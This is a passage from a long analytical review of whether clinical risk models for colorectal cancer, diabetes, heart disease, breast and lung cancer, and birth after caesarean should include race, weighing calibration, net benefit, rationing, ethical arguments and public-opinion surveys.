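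The researchers fitted four models of the risk of recurrence within three years. The simplest left out race. The second included race and let its effect vary with cancer stage. The third let race change the weight of every input, and the fourth used a separate equation for each racial group. The researchers predicted each patient's risk with a model fitted to the four-fifths of the data that excluded that patient, so the patient's own outcome could not influence the prediction.

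They compared groups on calibration, the c statistic and errors at a 5% decision threshold. The errors were missed recurrences (false negatives), false alarms (false positives), and high-risk or low-risk results that turned out wrong. For each measure, they defined racial bias as the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. They set the threshold low because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. About three-quarters of patients were above it. The table compares the first two models, with net benefit shown as a percentage of the highest value possible in each group.

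| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| c statistic, race-unaware | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| c statistic, race-aware | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Recurrences missed, race-unaware | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race-aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
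| False alarms, race-unaware | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False alarms, race-aware | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |
| Net benefit, race-unaware | 62.7% | 72.5% | 65.2% | 65.7% |
| Net benefit, race-aware | 60.4% | 70.9% | 66.2% | 67.5% |

Leaving race out raised the share of recurrences that the model missed in every minority group. White patients were 53% of the cohort and had the lowest recurrence rate, so the race-unaware estimates were too low for many patients in other groups, as for group B in the invented example. A Hispanic patient with a true risk of 6% might get an estimate of 4.8% and miss the extra scans.

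The race-unaware model had a calibration slope of 1.00 overall but 1.51 for Black patients (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), because it overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Including race and its link to stage lowered the slope for Black patients to 1.09.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race improved fairness on several measures, but in their net benefit figures at the 5% threshold, the race-unaware model did better for both Black and white patients. Multiplying the published rates by the size of each group shows why. Each model missed about 34 recurrences in total. The race-aware model missed about ten more among white patients and about ten fewer among the others, but only one of those ten was in a Black patient, and the model raised about 47 more false alarms among Black patients. At a 5% threshold, one caught recurrence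 counts as much as 19 false alarms, so including race lowered net benefit for Black patients. It raised net benefit for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, among whom the race-aware model caught five more recurrences and raised about 75 more false alarms.

The better calibration for Black patients probably did little for this decision because much of the improvement was among high-risk patients, whom either model would flag. It could matter more for a decision with a higher threshold. For Hispanic patients, none of the four models had a higher net benefit than giving everybody intensive follow-up (67.5%).

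Some of the gains in fairness came from the model performing worse for Black patients, the group it had served best, and a narrower gap between groups doesn't by itself benefit anyone. The gap in c statistics narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047 mainly because the figure for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76. The share of flagged patients whose cancer returned also became more equal, partly because it fell from 20.1% to 18.1% among Black patients. The confidence intervals on all these figures are wide, so the c statistics may not really differ.

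The two more complicated models did not help. Letting race change the weight of every input lowered the c statistic to 0.68 for Hispanic patients and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. In the Asian and Pacific Islander group, the calibration slope also fell to 0.58, which suggests the predictions were too extreme. Only about 60 patients in that group had a recurrence, too few to estimate a full set of coefficients. Fitting a separate equation for each group had the same problem. Finding out whether these models are useful would take far larger minority samples.

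### When the same answer means less

Having a close relative with colorectal cancer raises a person's risk, so screening models usually include family history. A blank or a "no" in that field can mean that no relative had the disease, that nobody asked, or that the patient doesn't know. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* that if a family history of the disease is missed more often in one racial group, only a model that includes race can allow for the difference.

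The data came from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mostly at community health centres in twelve southeastern states. The sample was 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 without colorectal cancer, 69% of them Black and the rest white. In the baseline survey, 5.9% of Black and 8.4% of white participants reported a family history of the disease, while 7.2% and 4.4%, respectively, said they didn't know. Yet 1.5% of Black participants developed colorectal cancer over the next ten years, compared with 1.3% of white participants. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

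The researchers then fitted two models with the inputs of a National Institutes of Health screening tool, such as age, sex, earlier colonoscopies and smoking. One of them also included race and an interaction between race and family history. With F for a reported family history and B for a Black participant, both 1 or 0, the published odds ratios give this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = other inputs + 0.59F + 0.32B − 0.57FB

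A family history adds 0.59 to a white participant's log-odds of cancer, which multiplies the odds by 1.80. For a Black participant it adds 0.59 − 0.57 = 0.02, which leaves the odds almost unchanged. A Black participant without a reported history has log-odds 0.32 higher than a white participant without one, or 1.38 times the odds. The table assumes that a white participant with no family history has a ten-year risk of 1.2%. It shows the equation's results for people with the same other answers, and roughly what a model without race gives by averaging over the cohort's mix of Black and white participants.

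| Participant | Race-unaware | Race-aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, no reported family history | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| White, family history | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Black, no reported family history | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Black, family history | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The race-unaware model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. When participants reported no family history, it lowered the estimate too much for Black participants and too little for white participants. The race-aware model was better calibrated for both groups. Adding race barely improved how well the model ranked people by risk, which was poor either way. The c statistic rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants.

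The effect on who would be called in for screening was larger. Zink and colleagues flagged the half of participants with the highest predicted risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of those flagged with the race-unaware model and 74.4% with the race-aware model. Given the make-up of the cohort, the race-unaware model flagged about 48% of Black participants and 55% of white participants, though Black participants had more cancer. The race-aware model flagged about 54% and 41%, respectively. Because the number flagged was fixed, each additional Black participant flagged displaced a white participant. In a 2023 preprint of the study, *Race Corrections in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities*, the researchers acknowledge that they did not assess how this would affect access to screening in real clinics.

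### How much missing histories can explain

Race can in principle correct for unequal records, but missing family histories alone are too rare to explain this study's results. Suppose that 10% of both groups have an affected relative, that this multiplies risk by 1.8, and that half of the Black participants with an affected relative don't report it. Then about one in nineteen Black participants who report no family history actually has one, which raises that group's average risk by only 4%. A reported history should therefore still multiply a Black participant's risk by about 1.7, whereas the study found 1.02. The race term should be about 1.04, but the study found 1.38.

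Something else must have weakened family history as a predictor for Black participants. Wrong entries, such as a relative's stomach cancer reported as colorectal, may be the reason, since they dilute the group with a recorded history much faster than missing entries do. The difference may also be due to chance, though the interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.010). Zink and colleagues recognise that several kinds of misreporting could have contributed. The difference between the groups remained when they counted "don't know" as its own category and when they counted it as a "yes".

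The race term of 1.38 needs a separate explanation. It accounts for most of the change in who is flagged, because the interaction affects only the 5.9% of Black participants who reported a history. The researchers attribute the race term to several causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. Their results held when they added education, household income and insurance to the model.

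Unequal records could matter much more for a common risk factor. If 40% of people had a condition that multiplied risk by 1.8, and the records missed half of the cases in one group, a quarter of the people in that group with no recorded condition would have it. Their average risk would be 20% higher than if none of them had it. This could happen with high blood pressure and diabetes, which are common and often undiagnosed.

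### Biology, access or records

If family history predicted less in Black people for biological reasons, it should predict less however carefully researchers asked about it. Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues (2017), in *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer*, followed 75,999 women over 50 in the Women's Health Initiative, which asked how many relatives had colorectal cancer and at what age. Black women reported a family history almost as often as white women. Black women with a family history had 1.80 times the risk of those without one (1.10 to 2.93), and white women with a family history had 1.31 times the risk (1.11 to 1.55). Only 98 Black women developed the disease, 21 of them with a family history, so this is better evidence that family history matters for Black women than that it matters more for them than for white women.

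*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* covers cancers and the polyps most likely to become cancer. Family history was a predictor in the model for white patients (odds ratio 1.83) but not in the model for Black patients. This agrees with the Southern cohort, though an input can also drop out of a model simply because the sample is small. Race itself had little effect, with an odds ratio of 1.08 (0.75 to 1.54), which disagrees with the Southern cohort.

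Hospital records have larger gaps than research surveys. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (Chavez-Yenter, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients. At the University of Utah, 42.8% of white and 17.3% of Black patients had a family history of cancer on file, compared with 33.8% and 24.4% at NYU Langone in New York. If a race term reflected only differences in record quality, one fitted in Utah would overcorrect in New York. Records were also less complete for men than for women, and for Spanish speakers than for English speakers, so race accounts for only part of the gaps.

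Better records might remove the need for the interaction between race and family history. Harris, Bather and colleagues (2025), in *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation*, studied the same two systems, where 61% and 73% of patients had no family history of cancer on file. Among patients with a history on file, Black and white patients met the criteria for referral to genetic services about equally often. The disadvantage seems to arise earlier, when family history goes unrecorded. But patients with a recorded history may differ from those without one. In their preprint, Zink and colleagues suggest collecting better data alongside race adjustment or instead of it.

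Better family histories would not improve the recurrence model, which doesn't use them. For that model, the question is why cancer returns more often in Black patients. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Guideline-Concordant Care and Clinical Outcomes after Surgical Resection* (Lee, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,209 colon cancer patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York where every patient had insurance or could pay. Black, white and Hispanic patients received recommended treatment at nearly the same rates, yet the cancer returned within five years in 23.1% of Black patients, 15.6% of white patients and 15.8% of Hispanic patients.

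Unequal treatment after diagnosis is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Black patients were more likely to have cancer in their lymph nodes at diagnosis (44% compared with 34% of white patients), and more of them had diabetes. After adjustment for such differences, their risk of recurrence was 1.43 times that of white patients, but the estimate was imprecise (confidence interval 0.98 to 2.10) because there were only 153 Black patients. There was little evidence that tumour biology explained the difference. Poorly differentiated tumours, which tend to be aggressive, were more common in white patients, and a DNA repair defect often found in colon cancer was about as common in each group. Some studies in equal-access health systems, including the American military's, found no significant racial difference in outcomes, although service members are healthier than most patients.

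The Hispanic results suggest that a race term fitted at one hospital may not work at another. Hispanic patients had clearly more recurrences than white patients at Kaiser, but no more in New York. A term fitted in California would lead to unnecessary scans for Hispanic patients in New York. Race terms may transfer better in other cancers, and *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* reports that a breast cancer model was best calibrated in every group when it included race.

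### From a changed estimate to a patient's life

Neither study measured how using a model affected patients. Khor (2024) simulated these effects in *Incorporating Equity into Healthcare Decision Making Around New Technologies*, later published as *Evaluating Long-Term Health Disparity Impacts of Clinical Algorithms* (2026). The simulation followed 4,839 Kaiser patients with stage II or III colon cancer for 30 years. An existing calculator from the MD Anderson Cancer Center estimated each patient's risk of dying within five years from age, sex, stage, tumour grade and race, and patients above 15% received chemotherapy after surgery. For comparison, Khor deleted the race term without refitting the calculator.

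The simulation also accounted for errors in the recurrence label. Kaiser's records identify a recurrence from the care that follows it, so they miss recurrences, or record them late, in patients who don't get that care. Khor had reviewers read the notes of 342 patients to find when the cancer had come back, and added a stage to the simulation for recurrences not yet in the records.

Removing the race term meant that 13% fewer Black patients received chemotherapy. Black patients lost an average of 0.07 quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Average health across all patients did not change, because gains among Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander patients offset this loss. The gap between Asian and Pacific Islander patients, who had the best expected health, and Black patients, who had the worst, widened by 0.13 quality-adjusted life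 years. About half of that increase came from Black patients' losses and the rest from Asian and Pacific Islander patients' gains.

Including the race term thus made the calculator better for Black patients and worse for others. Compared with the chemotherapy decisions doctors had actually made, the race-aware calculator improved the health of Black and white patients and slightly worsened that of Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Even with the race term deleted, the calculator narrowed the gap from 1.55 years under ordinary practice to 1.48, and the race-aware version narrowed it to 1.35. These results assume that every patient accepts the recommended treatment and that chemotherapy works equally well in every group. Khor also cautions that refitting the calculator without race might have produced different results.

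## Diabetes screening and the practical value of including race

Most studies of race terms measure only accuracy or the number of decisions that change. Few estimate what patients gain or lose, as Khor's chemotherapy simulation did, but researchers have done so for diabetes screening. Leaving out race causes large errors in a patient's estimated risk, but these errors harm most patients very little unless there are too few tests or treatments for everyone who would benefit.

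### Two patients near the threshold

About one American in ten has type 2 diabetes, which can damage the heart, kidneys and eyes. Finding it early helps, but testing costs money and often requires time off work. Screening guidance therefore targets people whose risk is high enough to justify testing, and earlier research put that threshold at about 1.5%.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) fitted risk models to a national health survey of about 18,000 adults aged 18 to 70. One model used only age and body mass index (BMI). For a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5, it estimates a 1.9% risk of diabetes, but only 1.3% of white people of that age and BMI have the disease. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, it estimates 1.15%, when the true figure is close to 2%. The model therefore wrongly recommends testing the white patient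 and not the Asian patient. A model that also includes race makes the correct recommendation for both.

The race-unaware model would leave nearly 14% of Asian adults without a test they could expect to benefit from. It would send about 9% of white adults for a test whose expected drawbacks outweigh its benefits. It also underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic adults, but this changes few decisions because about nine in ten of them have a risk above the 1.5% screening threshold.

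A model with only two inputs leaves a lot for race to explain, but adding more inputs did not remove the errors by race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, used the same survey and added sex, height, weight, the most the person had ever weighed, waist circumference, depression, diabetes in close relatives, income, health insurance and whether the person felt sure of having enough food. Some of these are crude measures of a person's circumstances, and a survey taken in adulthood misses childhood, as it did in the lung studies. Still, a clinic would rarely know more than this about a patient, so better data are unlikely to replace race in this model soon.

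Under-diagnosis is less of a concern here than in models fitted to hospital records, because the survey includes laboratory tests that should detect some undiagnosed diabetes.

### What a correct decision is worth

Coots and colleagues then put a value on the errors. They counted the cost of one screening test as 1 unit and the benefit of finding a case of diabetes as 70 units. A person whose true risk is p can then expect to gain:

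gain from screening = 70p − 1

The gain from testing is zero when p is 1/70, or about 1.4%, roughly the recommended threshold. If a unit is worth $100, the Asian patient with a 2% risk loses $40 by missing the test, and the white patient with a 1.3% risk loses $9 by having one. Someone with a 20% risk would gain $1,300 from a test, but both models recommend one, so including race adds no benefit for that person.

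The table shows the share of each group that the race-aware model places above the threshold, according to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, and the results Coots and colleagues calculated for including race.

| Group | Above the 1.5% threshold | Same decision with or without race | Average gain per person from including race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 93% | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 76% | 93% | $1.60 |
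| Hispanic | 90% | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 88% | 97% | $0.04 |

The gain from including race averages $1.50 a person across the whole population. For the 16% of Asian adults whose screening decision changes, it is nearly $50 each, a modest but worthwhile amount. These dollar figures depend on how much people value an hour off work, and Coots and colleagues treat them as illustrative. The pattern held when they varied the value of finding a case. Even the small average gain would total $150 million across 100 million adults.

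The near-zero gains for Black and Hispanic adults are the most awkward result for both sides of the debate. Critics of race-unaware models often argue that the loss of accuracy harms minority patients. In diabetes screening it does harm Asian adults, but Black adults lose almost nothing, even though the model also underestimates their risk.

### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers applied this reasoning to three race-aware models that American guidelines recommended: the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart disease and two National Cancer Institute tools for breast and lung cancer.

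They lacked the data to refit these models without race, so they averaged race out. For each patient they calculated the risk as if the patient were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian, with everything else unchanged. They then weighted the four results by how common each group is among people with the same other inputs:

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, race r) × P(race r | x)

The Pooled Cohort Equations gave the 60-year-old woman in the heart disease section a ten-year risk of 8.5% if she was Black and 4.8% if she was white. If 15% of women with her readings are Black and the rest get the white equation, a model without race would estimate her risk at 0.15 × 8.5 + 0.85 × 4.8, or about 5.4%, whatever her race. The threshold for recommending a statin is 7.5%, so a Black woman with these readings would lose the recommendation. A white woman's estimate would be a little too high, but she would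 be below the threshold either way.

This is close to what a careful refit with the same inputs would produce, and it keeps the estimates right on average. It doesn't account for new inputs that might make up for leaving out race, though Coots and colleagues say adding such inputs would be the better way to build such a model.

The averaged estimates were badly calibrated for minority patients. They underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian patients' risk of both cancers and Hispanic patients' risk of lung cancer. The estimates for white patients, who were the majority, hardly changed.

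To value the decisions, the researchers set the benefit of treating someone who has or will get the disease at 1, less the cost of treatment. Because the threshold t is the point where costs and benefits balance, that cost must equal t. The expected gain from treating a patient with true risk p is then:

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

This is the usual net benefit formula multiplied by 1 − t. A patient's stake in the decision is the distance between their true risk and the threshold. The Black woman above loses 8.5 − 7.5 = 1 percentage point of benefit, so a hundred women like her would together lose the equivalent of one fully successful treatment.

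| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Threshold | 7.5% over ten years | 1.67% over five years | 2% over five years |
| Same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit per 10,000 people, race-unaware | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Added by including race | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

Including race improved the total by about 0.5% for heart disease, 1% for lung cancer and 4% for breast cancer. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from any of the three models. The groups that gained most had the worst calibration errors: Black patients for heart disease, Asian patients for breast cancer and Hispanic patients for lung cancer.

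These gains are small for two reasons. Most patients are far enough from the threshold that correcting the estimate doesn't move them across it. For example, a patient whose estimated risk rises from 20% to 25% gets a statin either way. Those who do cross are mostly close to the threshold on both estimates, so changing the decision makes little difference to their expected benefit. Dividing the added net benefit by the share of changed decisions gives a rough average distance from the threshold of about one percentage point for patients whose statin recommendation changed, and about a third of a point for those whose lung scan recommendation changed.

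The exact figures are less certain than the principle. The study assumes that the race-aware models are correct, but the Pooled Cohort Equations were not. Those equations also treated Asian and Hispanic patients as white, so the study could not detect any benefit from distinguishing these groups. The breast cancer data lacked family histories, so the researchers assigned them at random using national rates for each race.

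The assumption that treatment helps every group equally may matter more. Black women in the United States get breast cancer less often than white women but are 40% more likely to die of it. If they benefit more from prevention, a risk threshold that is right for white women is too high for Black women, and correcting their estimated risk would not fix that. Coots and colleagues accept that including race could be more valuable if benefits differ between groups. They checked one possible source of such a difference, age, and found that models with and without race selected patients of nearly the same ages.

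The colorectal recurrence models fit the general pattern, since including race changed many of their error rates but barely affected their net benefit. Switching to PREVENT changed many more statin decisions, but mostly because it uses newer data.

### When there is not enough for everyone

The argument that including race brings small gains assumes that the threshold is set where benefits and costs balance. When a treatment is scarce, the threshold rises to the level that uses up the supply, and patients just below it may lose a lot by going untreated.

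If only people with a heart risk above 12% (about the riskiest quarter) could have statins, a Black patient with a true risk of 13% and a race-unaware estimate of 11% would miss out on 13 − 7.5 = 5.5 points of benefit. At the ordinary 7.5% threshold, the patient would qualify with either estimate. Under the 12% rule, Coots and colleagues found that including race raised net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from 533 with the race-unaware model. In the diabetes study, testing only the riskiest half of Americans would put the threshold at about 6%, and the gain to minority patients from including race would be roughly ten times as large as without that limit.

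Some of that gain is offset by losses to other patients. A white patient with a race-unaware estimate of 12.5% and a true risk of 11.5% gets the drug under the race-unaware model but not when race is included, and so loses 4 points. The patient who gets the drug instead gains 5.5 points, so the total improves by only 1.5. When treatment is rationed, then, including race mainly changes who gets it. Statins are cheap and nobody rations them, and the researchers use the example only to show the principle. For breast cancer, including race added little even under scarcity.

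Ladin and colleagues give a more realistic case, a lifestyle programme for people with blood sugar just below the diabetic range. Among 1.1 million such patients, Black patients were about 35% more likely than white patients to develop diabetes. If the programme took the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, they report, Black patients would make up 31% of participants with a race-unaware model and 51% with a race-aware one. The 51% figure is hard to believe as worded, because in a nationally representative sample it would require nearly every Black patient to be in the top quarter. The percentages more likely describe the share of Black patients who would get a place. Even on that reading, the change is far larger than any in the table above.

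Some American states faced this choice during the Covid-19 pandemic, when antiviral drugs were scarce, and used race among other factors to decide who was at highest risk. Ladin and colleagues also warn that an ordinary decision between doctor and patient becomes rationing when supplies run low.

### The case for using every useful predictor

The economist Charles Manski makes the strongest general argument for including race. Manski (2022), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, treats a doctor as someone who tries to do the best for each patient given what is known about them. If x stands for the usual inputs and z for one more, such as race, then knowing z can't make the doctor's decisions worse on average. In the notation used above:

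average over z of max(p(x, z) − t, 0) ≥ max(p(x) − t, 0)

The left side is the benefit when the doctor decides separately for each group, and the right side is the benefit when the doctor makes one decision for everyone with the same x. The left side can't be smaller, because a doctor who knows z can ignore it. For women like the 60-year-old, the left side is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 points and the right side is zero. The same reasoning holds within each race, since each gets the decision that suits it best.

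Manski concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races. His proof supports only the weaker claim that leaving race out can't help any group and will harm those whose best decision it changes. The effect can be small. In the diabetes figures, it is four cents for the average Black adult.

The proof also depends on assumptions that don't always hold. The estimated risks must be accurate, which they aren't when illness in one group goes unrecorded. There must be enough data to estimate each group's risk, and Khor's separate equations for colorectal cancer recurrence performed poorly for the smaller groups. One patient's care must also not affect another's, which isn't true when care is rationed, the situation in which race matters most.

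Like Ladin and colleagues, Manski holds that a predictor needs no causal explanation. Doctors use a mother's breast cancer to predict a daughter's without knowing how much of the link is genetic and how much comes from a shared environment. He responds to the charge that race terms deepen inequity by arguing that a doctor who does the best for every patient is already acting fairly. His argument holds for a screening test, but it doesn't answer critics who doubt that the records behind the estimate are fair.

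In *What is the general Welfare* (2025), Manski quotes a commentator named Briggs, who grants that the best decisions use every predictor but objects that "race is not the same as every other covariate" because it stands in for a mixture of other things, many of them social. A mother's breast cancer also stands in for a mixture of things, though, so Briggs's point is better read as a warning about precision. A model that treats "Asian" as one group can be right for Asian people on average and wrong for most of them, as the differences between PREVENT's results for South Asian, Chinese and Korean adults suggest. Ladin and colleagues also worry about giving a whole group a single coefficient. Better categories would help, but a crude category can still be better than no category.

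Stigma and lost trust are harder to weigh because nobody has measured them, but even small harms could outweigh the small gains in diabetes screening. Under the values Coots and colleagues used, a test is worth $600 to a person with a 10% risk. If the use of race led one Black adult in 15,000 with that level of risk to skip the test, the loss would cancel the average gain to Black adults. Among Asian adults, it would take about one in 80. These are only break-even points, but they explain why Coots and colleagues, who find race-aware models more accurate, still think a doctor could reasonably do without them.

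### Purpose as the deciding question

The health economist Anirban Basu argued in 2023 that whether leaving out race makes a model better or worse depends on what the model is for. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, he starts from the idea of equal opportunity, under which people's health should not depend on circumstances they can't control, such as race or their parents' income. Their own efforts may legitimately affect their health, but past barriers shape those efforts too.

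Basu separates models that detect a present condition from models that forecast a future one. For detection, he favours including race because leaving it out carries existing inequities into the diagnosis. For forecasts, his view depends on how the result will be used. He would include race in some models if help goes to those likely to do worst (a compensation principle), but leave it out if help goes to those likely to do best (a reward principle). In the second case, a lower forecast for Black patients may partly reflect appointments missed or medicine not taken because of hardship, and including race would make these patients less likely to get help. He adds that leaving race out reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the other inputs carry some of the same information.

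In lung cancer screening, a model that predicts who will get the disease gives priority to Black smokers, whose risk is higher. Other models predict how many years of life a scan would save, and a shorter life expectancy lowers that figure. Coots and colleagues note in their review of health algorithms that Black Americans' shorter life expectancy may reflect income and where people live, so a race-aware model that predicts years saved could give Black smokers lower priority because of poverty.

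Basu's distinction is more useful than a single rule for all rationing, but it assumes the prediction is right. Although the heart failure score was compensatory, giving care to the patients at highest risk, its race term may still have directed care away from Black patients who needed it.

The GUIDE panel convened by Ladin and colleagues also based its advice on how a model would be used, putting accuracy first in shared decisions and reducing disparities first in rationing. At least 75% of the panel had to agree with each statement. Members started from two principles that can conflict: nobody should be treated differently because of race, and a policy should not deepen the disadvantage of a group that already has less.

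One of the panel's conditions for using race in shared decisions is that it can change some of them. That condition is easy to meet even when the benefit is small. The diabetes model meets it, and so does the breast cancer model, where the benefit of including race is equivalent to about one successful treatment per 20,000 women. Ladin and colleagues recognise this problem and, citing the diabetes study, accept that a race-unaware model may often be preferable for shared decisions even when it is less accurate. David Kent and Sharad Goel worked on both papers, so this is not a fully independent endorsement of the diabetes result.

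Much of the panel's other advice concerns openness:

- Developers should explain why they included race, report accuracy separately for each racial group and record race in the same way when building a model as when using it.
- Anyone who uses a model to ration care should check how it distributes that care by race, keep checking, and give the people affected a say when principles of fairness conflict.
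- Doctors and health systems should tell patients when a model uses their race.

### What the public prefers

When Manski first made his case, he knew of no research on how many Americans object to the use of race in estimating their risk. Researchers have since run two surveys on this question. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,750 American adults. About 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20% wanted race left out. Objections were more common among Black (29%) and Hispanic respondents (30%) than among Asian and white respondents (17% each). The people most likely to object include the groups for whom race made almost no difference in diabetes screening.

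The question may have overstated support, since few people would turn down "all available information". Only 50% disagreed with a blunter statement that doctors should use race under no circumstances, while 22% agreed.

The other is the January 2026 multinational survey behind the lung function preferences mentioned earlier. According to *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine*, the 994 respondents came in roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic categories, and only 12.8% said that doctors should never use race. For calculators for lungs, kidneys and heart disease, 40.0% to 47.6% preferred the race-specific version and 16.7% to 28.2% preferred the race-free one. Answers were similar among people who had experienced racism in health care. The respondents were online volunteers with a median age of 32, so the results can't be taken to represent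 any country's patients.

Many of the same people did not feel well represented by the categories, with shares ranging from 22.1% for the fracture calculator to 42.9% for the heart calculator.

Neither survey offers much support to developers who hope to replace race with measures of deprivation. In the multinational survey, the share of people comfortable with using race in a cancer calculator exceeded the share uncomfortable by 62 percentage points, compared with 14.5 points for postcode. Among Americans, 9% were uncomfortable with the use of race, 22% with ZIP code and 39% with income. People may dislike giving their income to a doctor for reasons unrelated to prediction, and a questionnaire answer doesn't show how much accuracy someone would give up to keep their income private.

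In the American survey, 31% of respondents were uncomfortable with a doctor using their race without asking, but only 8% were uncomfortable if the doctor discussed how and why it was used. Fewer than one in eleven remembered a doctor ever telling them that race had played a part in a decision about their care.

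## Outcomes shaped by past care: birth after caesarean and care-management programmes

Manski's proof that an extra predictor can't make decisions worse assumes that the model accurately estimates the right outcome. In two widely used American models, the recorded outcome depended partly on how doctors and hospitals had treated earlier patients. One was a calculator for birth after a caesarean, which used race until 2021. The other selected patients for extra nursing support and never used race.

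### The 2007 birth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth. Roughly three in four attempts succeed, sparing her an operation that becomes riskier each time. If the attempt fails, she has an unplanned caesarean during labour, which causes more complications than a planned one. The old scar can also tear. Rubashkin (2022), in *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine*, puts the risk of a tear at 0.5%. One tear in twelve kills the baby or damages its brain, so this happens in about one attempt in 2,400. The ethicists he cites regard both choices as reasonable, so the decision should depend mostly on what the woman wants.

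American hospitals became wary of attempts at vaginal birth after caesarean in the late 1990s. Among women with an earlier caesarean, the share who gave birth vaginally fell from 28.3% in 1996 to 9.2% in 2004. It had risen to 14.7% by 2021, according to *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery*. A tool that identified the women most likely to succeed looked like a safe way to raise the rate.

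The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of research hospitals with federal funding, produced one in 2007. For *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007), its researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,660 women at 19 academic hospitals who had attempted a vaginal birth after one caesarean. The chance of success is e^w / (1 + e^w), where:

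w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI + 0.888 [any earlier vaginal birth] + 1.003 [vaginal birth since the caesarean] − 0.632 [caesarean for a reason likely to recur] − 0.671 [if Black] − 0.680 [if Hispanic]

Each of the last two terms roughly halves a woman's odds of success. Take a 30-year-old with a BMI of 30 whose only child was born by caesarean because the baby was breech. Her predicted chance of success is 69% if she is white and 53% if she is Black or Hispanic. The drop is smaller for a woman whose chance is already very high, perhaps from 95% to 91%. Estimates of the penalty therefore vary: some put it at 5 to 15 percentage points, while Horsfall and colleagues give 15–18%.

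The penalty affected care because some doctors treated a score of 60% as a cut-off. MFMU researchers had found that among women scoring below 60%, the mother or baby had a complication in 3.1% of attempted vaginal births and 1.5% of planned caesareans. Rubashkin objects that doctors heard "twice the risk" when the difference was 1.6 percentage points, or one extra complication for every 63 women. In a survey he cites, about one in five nurse-midwives said that the calculator was used to discourage or forbid attempts at vaginal birth.

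*Automating Racism* (Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked in practice, drawing on interviews with 17 clinicians and 31 patients in 2019 and 2020 and recordings of 14 appointments. One obstetrician described a rule that anyone who scored below 63% had a caesarean. Under that rule, the 30-year-old above could have attempted a vaginal birth if she was white but not if she was Black. A patient with a Hispanic mother and a white father scored 40% as Hispanic and 56% as white, and her doctor hinted that she should choose white. A Black woman who scored 12% found a supportive doctor and gave birth vaginally.

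These interviews show how a score can become a rule, but not how often this happened. Only five of the patients were Black, counting one of mixed descent, and 28 of the 31 lived in Northern California, where the hospitals in the study used no cut-off. Rubashkin and colleagues write that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients, which is plausible, but a study of this kind cannot establish it.

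### Whose decision the label records

In the MFMU records, a failed attempt means that a doctor ended the labour and operated. Sometimes there is no alternative, but often the doctor judges that labour has gone on too long or that the baby's heartbeat looks worrying, when another doctor might have waited. If doctors operated sooner on Black women, the regression would assign a negative coefficient to being Black, and the next doctor would read it as a fact about the patient's body.

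There is little direct evidence that this happened. Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, reviewed 1,905 births in one health system. When an attempt failed, doctors were more likely to blame "maternal status" if the woman was Black. That category included exhaustion, a wish to stop and a torn uterus. A doctor could have influenced the first two, but not the third.

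Biological explanations have a worse history. According to slides from the New York City government, an 1886 account described the narrower pelvis attributed to non-white women as an "animalized arrangement". In 2019, a year before their article on race in medicine generally, Darshali Vyas and colleagues published a paper criticising the birth-after-caesarean calculator. Consumer Reports dates public resistance to the race terms from that paper.

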